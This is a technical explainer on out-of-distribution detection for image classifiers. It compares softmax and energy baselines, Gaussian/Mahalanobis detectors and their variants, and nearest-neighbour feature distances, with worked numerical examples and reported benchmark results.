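# Out-of-distribution detection with deep features: nearest-neighbour, virtual-logit and self-supervised methods compared

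## What does an out-of-distribution detector decide, and from what?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model is unlike the data the model was trained on. For example, a skin-lesion classifier may receive a photograph of healthy skin, or of a condition absent from its training set, and it will still return one of the diagnoses it was trained on, often with a high probability. A detector runs alongside the classifier and either accepts each input, so the prediction stands, or flags it, so a person or fallback procedure takes over. Most of the research is on image classifiers, and much of it is on post-hoc detectors, which work on a trained network without retraining it.

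Open-set recognition, novelty detection and anomaly detection are closely related to out-of-distribution detection, and their methods overlap heavily. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates them by set-up. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and tests on all of them, novelty detection has a single normal class, and anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples in the training data.

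### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-50 is a widely used image network, trained here on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A photograph of a dog, for example, enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or roughly 150,000 numbers. Successive layers transform these into 2,048 numbers at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. This list of 2,048 numbers is the feature vector, or feature for short, and the part of the network that computes it is the backbone.

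One simple step remains. For each class the network stores 2,048 weights and a constant. It multiplies the feature by the weights, number by number, adds up the products and adds the constant, and the result is that class's logit, its raw score. With x for the feature, W for the table of weights and b for the constants, the 1,000 logits are

l = Wᵀx + b.

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

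pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(l_C)),

where C is the number of classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, and no output stands for "none of these".

Suppose a classifier has only three classes: dog, cat and horse. A photograph of a dog produces the logits 9, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives "dog" a probability of 99.9%. A photograph of a crab produces the logits 5, −2 and −3. Every logit is lower by 4, which should mean much weaker evidence for all three classes, but dividing by the sum cancels any drop that the logits share, so "dog" again gets 99.9%.

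Real classifiers can also be confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, describe a model that confidently labels a crab "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities, and the probabilities are rarely spread evenly over the classes.

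### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same kind of data, with the same classes, as the training set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for detectors, formally defines a distribution as out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to a reference if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the reference has practically none. Nobody can check that condition for photographs, so in practice an image is OOD if what it shows belongs to none of the training classes, such as a car shown to a classifier of animals.

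The label rule separates a change of meaning from a change of appearance. Blurring a dog photograph, redrawing it as a cartoon or taking it with another camera changes the pixels but not the correct label, "dog". This is covariate shift, and Zhang and colleagues count the blurry dog as ID. Not everyone agrees that a detector should accept it, since the classifier may well misclassify a badly blurred dog. OOD detection is also a different task from catching the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labels a clear photograph of a dog as a cat, the input is still ID, and the detector is correct to accept it.

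Near-OOD inputs are harder to tell from the training data than far-OOD inputs, but researchers draw the line between the two differently. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues go by content, counting pictures of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. That approach doesn't work for the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet, so they group the test sets by how well detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD inputs harder partly by construction. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) instead measure each test set's distance from the training data, using the features of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, and sort the test sets into near, mid and far. The grouping of a test set can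 therefore change with the training set. Photographs of house numbers are mid for networks trained on the CIFAR images but far for a network trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

### The score, the threshold and the two usual measures

A detector computes one number per input, the outlier score, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. A higher score means more likely OOD. (Many papers flip the sign and report a score of normality, which changes nothing except the direction of the comparison.)

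The user sets the threshold from ID data alone. For example, they can score 1,000 ID images that were not used in training and put the threshold just above the 950th-lowest score, so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that this procedure needs no information about the unknown inputs. This is useful because nobody has a representative sample of everything that might turn up. The user chooses the 5% false-alarm rate in advance, but learns only later, if at all, how many OOD inputs the detector accepts.

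Researchers compare detectors mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen ID input. If three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 3 and two OOD inputs score 2.5 and 4, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector that scores every OOD input above every ID input gets 100%.

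AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated several detectors with an AUROC of 100%. One had a wide gap between its ID and OOD scores, while another had a gap so narrow that a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors. None of the usual measures differed between these two detectors.

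FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures a detector at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. This definition treats ID as the "positive" class, but some papers do the reverse. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, but FPR95 is not. One of the detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated had an FPR95 of 46% under one convention and 80% under the other.

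A practical reason to prefer the version with ID as positive is that its threshold depends only on ID data, so the same threshold applies to every kind of OOD input, as it would in use. The other version needs OOD examples to find the threshold that catches 95% of them, and that threshold changes with each test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to tailoring the threshold to the test data in this way.

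### Why most alarms can be false

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs, and the detector's FPR95 is 40%.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All inputs | 9,445 | 555 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises 495 false alarms, so about 11% of its alarms are right. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero, which would catch all 100, would raise 495 false alarms at this threshold, and only 17% of its alarms would be right. Raising that share further requires a threshold that accepts more ID inputs, which would also miss more OOD ones. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, the original detector would catch 600 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be right.

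Hendrycks and Gimpel warned early on that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of alarms that are right, so AUPR, unlike AUROC, depends on the ratio of the two groups. The ratio in the test therefore has to resemble the ratio in use. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one OOD input to every five ID inputs, a much higher share than one in a hundred.

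### Two baselines that use only the class scores

The oldest detector in regular use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. Its outlier score is

MSP score = −max(p₁, …, p_C),

so an input whose top class gets a low probability looks suspicious. Given the crab and the noise this might seem hopeless, but a detector needs only the order of the scores. The digit classifier that gave noise an average of 91% was usually more confident still on real digits, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. The probability is a poor statement of confidence and a fairly useful way of ranking inputs.

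Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back one step, to the logits. Their energy score is

energy(x) = −log(exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(l_C)).

The energy is close to the negative of the largest logit, so strong evidence for any known class makes it low. In the toy example, the dog has an energy of −9.0 and the crab −5.0, although their probabilities are identical. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair from a CIFAR-10 network. An image of the kind the network was trained on has a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a house number has a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. The energies differ more clearly because the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. These move in opposite directions, so adding them cancels much of the signal.

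Over six OOD test sets, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 of that CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on house numbers and textures. When Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, energy raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 89.5% but left near-OOD AUROC unchanged at about 76%. Both scores take almost no computation, so a detector that stores or processes features has to outperform them to justify the extra work.

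### What the logits leave out

Features can probably support better detection than logits, because the logits discard some of the information in the features. ResNet-50 maps 2,048 feature values linearly to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. As a smaller example, suppose a network has three feature values and two logits, which equal the first two feature values. The features (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 50) then both give the logits 4 and 1. If the third value stayed near 0 throughout training, the second input is clearly abnormal, but no score computed from the logits alone can distinguish it from the first.

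Softmax also discards the level that all logits share, and MSP then keeps only the largest probability. Wang and colleagues tested how much the information lost between features and logits matters, using a large ImageNet network. A score based only on the angle between a feature and the directions that the class weights use reached an AUROC of 95.5% on photographs of textures, higher than the scores based on logits or probabilities. Such scores did worse on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a score that ignores the class weights has no information about which known class an input resembles.

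The counting argument does not hold for every network. A standard vision transformer, a newer type of image network, has only 768 numbers in its feature, so 1,000 logits can in principle preserve them all. But the logits still weight each direction in feature space by how useful it is for telling the known classes apart, and an input can be unusual in a direction that hardly matters for that.

Four approaches try to recover the missing information from the features. The Gaussian detector summarises the training features by the mean of each class and their common spread. It scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean, which gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. The nearest-neighbour detector stores the training features themselves and measures how far the input lies from the k-th closest of them, without assuming that each class has a Gaussian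 distribution. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) takes the residual, the part of the feature outside the main directions of the training data, and turns its length into the logit of an extra, artificial class, which is compared with the logits of the real classes. Self-supervised outlier scoring instead changes how the backbone is trained. The backbone learns, without labels, to match altered copies of the same image, and the detector then measures how far an input lies from the training data in the resulting feature space.

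## How does a Gaussian model of the features detect outliers?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Gaussian detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The detector models the features of each class as a Gaussian centred on the class mean and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean. Fitting it takes one pass over the labelled training images.

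### Class means, a shared covariance matrix and a distance

The first step is to average the features of each class c, which gives a mean vector μ_c. The second is to measure how the training features scatter around those means. For every training feature x, subtract the mean of its class, multiply the difference by its own transpose to get a matrix, and average these matrices over the whole training set:

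Σ = average of (x − μ_c)(x − μ_c)ᵀ.

Σ is the covariance matrix, which all classes share. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature value, and the other entries show which values tend to rise and fall together. A separate matrix for each class would be hard to estimate, because ImageNet-1K has only about 1,200 images per class while a ResNet-50 feature has 2,048 values. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer points than dimensions has no inverse.

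The third step needs that inverse. The distance from an input's feature x to class c is

d_c(x) = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c),

and the outlier score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. (Strictly, d_c is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which puts the inputs in the same order.)

Suppose features have only two values, and the four training images of dogs have the features (13, 13), (7, 7), (11, 9) and (9, 11). Their mean is (10, 10). Each value has a variance of 5, and the covariance between the two is 4. For an input that differs from the mean by u in the first value and v in the second, the formula works out as

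d = (5u² − 8uv + 5v²) / 9.

Two new inputs, (12, 12) and (12, 8), both lie 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, but d is 0.9 for the first and 8 for the second. The two values mostly rise and fall together in the training data, so 12 with 8 is an unusual combination, even though each value is within the training range of 7 to 13. If a cat class had the same scatter around a mean of (20, 4), d from that class would be 128 for the first input and 73 for the second. Dog would still be the nearest class for both, so their outlier scores would remain 0.9 and 8.

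### Why Lee and colleagues chose a Gaussian

The choice comes from a connection with softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the logarithm of the class's density at x is a constant minus half of d_c(x). Multiplying out the distance gives

d_c(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when softmax compares the classes. This leaves a weighted sum of the feature values plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. The cancelled term grows as an input moves far from all the classes, so the Gaussian score, which keeps this term, can flag an input that softmax classifies with high confidence.

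A softmax classifier can also perform well on features that are not Gaussian, so the argument does not work in reverse. Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As a check, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and got about the same accuracy as the network's own softmax layer. This shows that the class means are useful for classification, but it gives little evidence about the shape of each class's distribution. Sun and colleagues later rejected normality with a formal test.

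Lee and colleagues tested the detector on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. MSP reached an AUROC of 89.9% and the Gaussian score 93.9%. They then made two additions. The first changes every pixel slightly to bring the feature closer to its nearest class mean, then scores the altered image, which separated ID from OOD inputs more widely in their experiments. The second takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers of the network. Each alone raised the AUROC to about 98%, and together they raised it to 99.1%. FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP, 45.5% for the plain Gaussian score and 3.6% for the version with both additions. Many later papers leave out these additions, even though much of the method's early reputation rests on them.

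### Which directions separate known from unknown inputs?

The covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the training features vary without correlation. The variance along each is its eigenvalue, λ. In the dog example, the features vary most along the diagonal on which both values rise together (λ = 9) and least along the other diagonal (λ = 1). If t₁, t₂, … are an input's offsets from the mean along these directions, then

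ordinary squared distance = t₁² + t₂² + … + t_D²

squared Mahalanobis distance = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_D²/λ_D,

where D is the number of feature values. In the ordinary distance, a direction with a variance of 100 contributes on average a hundred times as much as one with a variance of 1. Dividing by λ makes the average contribution from ID inputs equal in every direction.

Whether rescaling helps depends on which directions best separate ID from OOD data. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) tested this on a self-supervised detector, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100, a similar set of tiny images in 100 other classes, as OOD. They measured how well the two datasets separated along each eigenvector. The directions with the largest eigenvalues separated them least, although these directions dominate the ordinary distance. Rescaling removes that dominance, so the more informative directions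 contribute more to the score.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues separated the two sets, while the average distances in the remaining directions were nearly the same. The two experiments differ in their training data, in the backbone and in whether class labels are used to compute the covariance, so we can't tell which difference reversed the pattern. They do show that large-variance directions can be informative. When they are, the Mahalanobis distance dilutes their signal by giving equal weight to hundreds of other directions.

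### Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts what all classes share

Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in which each input has 1,024 feature values. In the first value, two known classes have means of −1 and +1, OOD inputs have means of −3 and +3, and the standard deviation is 0.25. The other 1,023 values follow the same distribution for all inputs. An OOD input's first value lies about 2/0.25 = 8 standard deviations from the nearest known class, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other values add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation can easily hide the 64 added by the first value, and the AUROC was 83%, even though the first value alone separates the groups perfectly.

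Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, this time to all the training features together, ignoring the labels. With μ₀ and Σ₀ for its mean and covariance, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

relative score = min over c of d_c(x) − d₀(x), where d₀(x) = (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀).

For values that don't depend on the class, the two Gaussians are almost identical, so their contributions cancel. In the first value, the background Gaussian is much wider than either class's Gaussian because it covers both classes. An OOD input is therefore only about 3 standard deviations from the background mean, and subtracting 8 or 9 from 64 leaves most of the signal. The AUROC in the simulation rose to 100%.

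This correction still assumes the features are Gaussian, but it no longer treats a low density under the class models as enough to make an input OOD. It instead uses a likelihood ratio to test whether the class models fit the input worse than a general model of the training data does.

| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
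| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Known and unknown bacteria | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

Ren and colleagues report these AUROCs for networks trained from scratch. The bacteria task uses DNA sequences of 250 letters, with 10 known classes and 60 unknown ones. The improvement over the plain distance is large in two of the three tasks, but the lead over MSP is small for images. On the first task, Ren and colleagues also computed the plain distance from only the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The best choice, 76 directions, reached 79.7%, but choosing that number of directions required OOD data. The background distance alone reached only 52.9%, little better than guessing, so subtracting it mostly removes noise.

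The length of training also affects detection. In the bacteria experiment, the AUROC of the plain distance reached 66% early in training and then fell to 53%, while the classifier became more accurate. The relative distance improved along with the classifier.

The gains mostly disappeared on large pretrained networks that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on the ID classes). With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, a fine-tuned vision transformer scored 94.4% with the plain distance and 93.1% with the relative one. Before fine-tuning, it scored 67.2% and 79.9%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that known and unknown classes share, which leaves little for the background term to cancel.

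### Mahalanobis++ removes the length of the feature

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined the Gaussian assumption. They started with two ImageNet networks that gave surprising results on NINCO, an OOD test set that its creators cleaned of ImageNet objects. A SwinV2 transformer had 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but its Mahalanobis FPR95 was 58.2%. An older vision transformer, trained with the augreg recipe of augmentation and regularisation, was less accurate (84.5%) but had a much better FPR95 of 31.3%.

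The difference was visible in the lengths of the feature vectors. Gaussian vectors with many dimensions should have nearly the same length if they come from one class. With 1,024 values of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the length is almost always between 30 and 34. The augreg features roughly fit this pattern, but the SwinV2 lengths varied far more, within and between classes. Some classes also had a much larger spread than others, so no single covariance matrix could fit them all.

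As a result, the score partly measured feature length. Short features got low outlier scores whether ID or OOD, and many OOD images have short features. Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme case, because they cause little activity in the network. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the features of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them.

Their repair is to divide every feature by its length before doing anything else:

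x̂ = x / ‖x‖.

Normalisation scales each feature vector to length 1, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). The class means, covariance matrix and distances are then computed from the normalised features x̂. Normalisation brought the features closer to the model's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance matrix, though neither holds exactly. A score for how far the class variances deviate from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and stayed at 0.05 for the augreg network.

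Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD sets. The table gives the mean FPR95 over the networks.

| Score | Five OOD sets | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| Relative, with normalised features | 38.9% | 43.2% |

Normalising the features improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 networks, and for SwinV2 on NINCO it cut the FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. The relative distance adds little here on average, and once the features are normalised, subtracting the background distance makes the five-set average worse. Normalisation also helped SwinV2 on 17 simple tests with noise and other synthetic images. With the plain score, at least 10% of the images were wrongly accepted as in-distribution in ten of the tests, but with the normalised score this happened in none.

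Two of the three exceptions were augreg networks, whose feature lengths were already well-behaved. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Length can carry information as well as noise, and a detector that discards it cannot flag an input whose features are abnormal only in length.

*MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalised distance with the observation that distances to classes other than the nearest also help to separate ID from OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues' score uses only the smallest distance.

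### Why published results for "Mahalanobis" disagree

Two papers report very different results for what appears to be the same Mahalanobis detector on the same network, a common vision transformer called ViT-B/16. On the plant photographs of iNaturalist, Sun and colleagues report an FPR95 of 17.56%, while Wang and colleagues report 2.12%. Both took their iNaturalist images from the same earlier benchmark, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the gap. The results on textures also differ widely, at 70.5% and 25.2%, but the two papers may have used different texture images.

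Wang and colleagues used the officially released checkpoint (the network's saved weights), which its developers had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than ImageNet-1K. Wang and colleagues estimated the means and the covariance from the penultimate features of 200,000 training images. Sun and colleagues describe their network only as a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, which fits many checkpoints, and it is not clear how they estimated the covariance. The cause of the gap therefore cannot be established.

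A different checkpoint is a plausible explanation. Müller and Hein's comparison includes four ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K that differ mainly in their training. Over the same five test sets, their plain Mahalanobis FPR95 was 25.7%, 30.9%, 47.1% and 54.2%, and the network with the highest rate was the most accurate classifier of the four. Normalising the features narrowed the range to 27.5–38.2%, so much of the disagreement between checkpoints seems to come from feature length.

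The choice of layers can matter even more. On BiT, a variant of ResNet, Wang and colleagues got an average AUROC of 86.6% over four OOD sets using only the penultimate features. Adding features from lower layers, as Lee and colleagues had done, cut it to 56%, well below MSP's 77.3%. Yet lower layers had helped Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which may be enough to distinguish house numbers from CIFAR photographs but are less useful for telling one kind of natural photograph from another.

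Tuning the layer weights usually requires examples of OOD data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, refitted the weights with different OOD sets. The weights favoured shallow layers on one medical task, intermediate layers on another, and deeper layers on ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights. A multi-layer detector tuned on one kind of outlier may therefore do poorly on another.

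Results may also disagree because of differences in the covariance estimate. The distance divides by the variance in each direction, so if the true variance is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0005, that direction counts double. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusted the covariance and raised the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC on near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18 from 68.8% to 79.8%. Normalising the features can matter even more. For a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, Müller and Hein report an FPR95 of 95.5% with raw features and 44.5% with normalised ones. A result labelled only "Mahalanobis" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the checkpoint, layers, normalisation and covariance estimate.

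### Storage and computation

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the detector stores 1,000 means of 2,048 values each and one inverse covariance matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 values. That is about 6.2 million numbers, or 25 megabytes at four bytes each. The relative distance needs a second matrix and one more mean, which brings the total to about 42 megabytes. A vision transformer with 768 feature values needs about 5 megabytes for the plain version. These sizes do not grow with the number of training images.

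A more common complaint is the amount of computation. Wang and colleagues call the detector computationally demanding because it computes a distance to every class, and Sun and colleagues measured 35.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, against 7.0 for MSP. A standard rearrangement avoids most of the extra computation. The user factors the inverse covariance as Σ⁻¹ = AᵀA and multiplies all the class means by A in advance. Each new feature then needs one multiplication by A, after which the Mahalanobis distance to a class is the ordinary distance to its transformed mean. For ResNet-50 this takes about 6 million multiplications per image, whereas applying the full formula to each of the 1,000 classes takes more than 4 billion.

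## How do nearest-neighbour distances detect outliers?

The nearest-neighbour detector compares an input with the stored training features, so it doesn't assume that a class has a particular shape in feature space. Suppose the training photographs of boats form two separate clusters, one for boats seen from the side and one for boats seen from above. The class mean lies in the empty space between them. An unfamiliar input that lands on the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible outlier score, but its nearest-neighbour distance is large because no training image is nearby.

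Nearest-neighbour distances were used for anomaly detection before they were applied to classifiers. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes a detector that averages an image's distances to its two nearest training images in feature space. Sun and colleagues applied nearest neighbours to multi-class classifiers and found that the method does badly unless the features are normalised. A particular kind of training also improves it.

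### Are the features Gaussian?

Sun and colleagues used the Henze–Zirkler test, a standard test of whether multidimensional data are Gaussian, on the features of each class. The test rejected a Gaussian distribution at the 5% significance level. With enough data, however, such a test will reject even when the departure from a Gaussian is too small to affect detection, so the result alone does not show that the departure matters.

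Müller and Hein show that features can be far from Gaussian. They subtracted the class mean from each training feature of the SwinV2 network, sorted the resulting values along several directions, and compared each value with the one a Gaussian would have at the same rank. The features of SwinV2 and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would. The features of the augreg transformer, on which the Mahalanobis distance works well, were close to Gaussian.

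Müller and Hein also looked at which ID images the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged on SwinV2. If the Gaussian model fitted every class equally well, the false alarms would be spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. With about 50 test images per class and a false-alarm rate of 5%, roughly 920 classes would then have at least one. Only 634 did, rising to 728 when they normalised the features. The model therefore fits some classes much better than others, even after normalisation.

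### The algorithm

The user first passes every training image through the network, normalises its feature to length 1 and stores the result. A new input's feature gets the same treatment, and the detector computes its distance to every stored feature and sorts the distances. The outlier score is the k-th smallest:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z is the input's normalised feature and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored one. The detector flags the input if this distance exceeds the threshold.

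*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the distance from each stored feature to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored features, and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of these distances fall below. This requires no additional images. However, a network often places the features of its training images closer together than those of new images from the same classes, in which case the threshold would flag more than the intended 5% of new ID inputs.

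The method doesn't use the class labels of the stored features, though some other neighbour-based scores do. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes one such score, the Trust Score, which divides the distance to the nearest training feature outside the predicted class by the distance to the nearest one inside it. A ratio below 1 means that the input lies closer to another class than to the predicted one.

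### Why the features need normalising

Suppose the store holds three training features, (10, 0), (6, 1) and (9, −1), and k is 1. An ID input has the feature (20, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the training features but is about twice as long as the longest of them. An OOD input has the feature (3, 3), which is short and points in a different direction.

| Input | Distance with raw features | Distance with normalised features |
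|---|---|---|
| (20, 1), ID | 10.0 | 0.05 |
| (3, 3), OOD | 3.6 | 0.61 |

With raw features, the detector wrongly ranks the ID input as more of an outlier than the OOD input. The ID input is far from the stored features only because its feature vector is long. After normalisation it becomes (0.999, 0.050), almost the same as the stored (1, 0), while the OOD input becomes (0.707, 0.707), which is far from the stored features.

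Between normalised features, distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ.

With normalised features, the nearest neighbour is the training feature with the most similar direction. With raw features, distance also depends on length. Doubling the length of two features doubles the distance between them, although the angle stays the same.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images that share a label and pushes the others apart. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%. Without it, the detector was useless, since it must have accepted about 99% of the OOD images. This network's ID features were longer than its OOD features, as in the example, so without normalisation ID inputs often lay far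 from their own neighbours.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) plausibly attributes that difference in length to the training loss, which is lower when the correct class has a large logit. A logit is a weighted sum of the feature values, so the network can enlarge it by lengthening the feature, and it learns to do this for the kinds of images it sees in training. But the paper notes that unfamiliar images can also activate a network strongly.

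Müller and Hein found that the pattern often reverses on publicly available ImageNet networks. Natural OOD photographs from NINCO tended to have longer features than ImageNet photographs, and only noise and similar synthetic images tended to have shorter ones. When OOD features are longer, their length adds to their raw distance, so normalising removes a useful signal. The gain of 61 points came from one network and shouldn't be expected on every network. Still, normalisation also helps other density-based detectors. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) trained a separate network to estimate feature density, and normalising the features first substantially improved detection of far-OOD data.

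### Choosing k, the sample and the layer

A larger k protects against stray examples in the training set. Suppose the store in the example also contained a mislabelled picture with the feature (5, 5). This feature points in the same direction as the OOD input's, so with k = 1 the OOD input would have a distance of 0 and look in-distribution. With k = 2 its distance is 0.61 again, compared with 0.12 for the ID input.

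If k is larger than the number of training images in a class, even a typical member of the class has its k-th neighbour in another class, and the score partly measures how far apart the classes are. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000. Using a validation procedure from Hendrycks and colleagues, they chose 50 for CIFAR-10 (5,000 training images per class), 200 for CIFAR-100 (500 per class) and 1,000 for ImageNet (about 1,280 per class). These values range from 1% to almost 80% of the class size, with no obvious rule for guessing k on a new dataset. For ImageNet, the value chosen in validation was also the best on the four OOD test sets.

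Using a random 1% of the ImageNet training set, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, gave almost the same results. The average FPR95 went from 38.47% to 39.18% on the contrastive network, and from 54.68% to 54.32% on an ordinarily trained one. With both the full set and the sample, k is about 0.08% of the stored features, so the score estimates the same radius around the input, the one that contains 0.08% of the training data. The estimate is noisier with a sample of 12,800 images, but evidently the noise hardly affects the ranking.

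Contrastive training also allows distances to be measured in either of two layers. During training, a small extra network called the projection head compresses the 2,048 penultimate values to 128, and the loss applies to those. The penultimate features worked better than the projection head's outputs on all four test sets, and Sun and colleagues think this is because the larger vector preserves more information. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours, as in the older anomaly detector, did about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

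Adding ReAct, an earlier method by Sun and other co-authors, lowered the average FPR95 on the contrastive ImageNet network from 38.47% to 26.45%, a larger change than any reported from varying the sample size. ReAct caps unusually high feature values, which OOD inputs can produce in some positions.

### Storage and search time

ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images. At 2,048 values per feature and four bytes per value, the full store takes

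1,280,000 × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 10.5 gigabytes.

*CORE* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 10 gigabytes, for a complete index of the ImageNet training set. The Gaussian detector needs only about 25 megabytes for the same network, and the gap widens as the training set grows. A 1% sample cuts the nearest-neighbour store to about 0.1 gigabytes. Storing each value in two bytes, as *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* does, halves the size.

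Comparing an input with every stored feature takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, but graphics processors do these quickly, so the delay is modest. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image with the full store, against 7.0 for MSP. With the 1% sample, the search added no measurable time. Approximate search also saves time by skipping most of the comparisons, and it usually still finds neighbours that are nearly the closest. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) found that approximate search adds little time compared with running the network.

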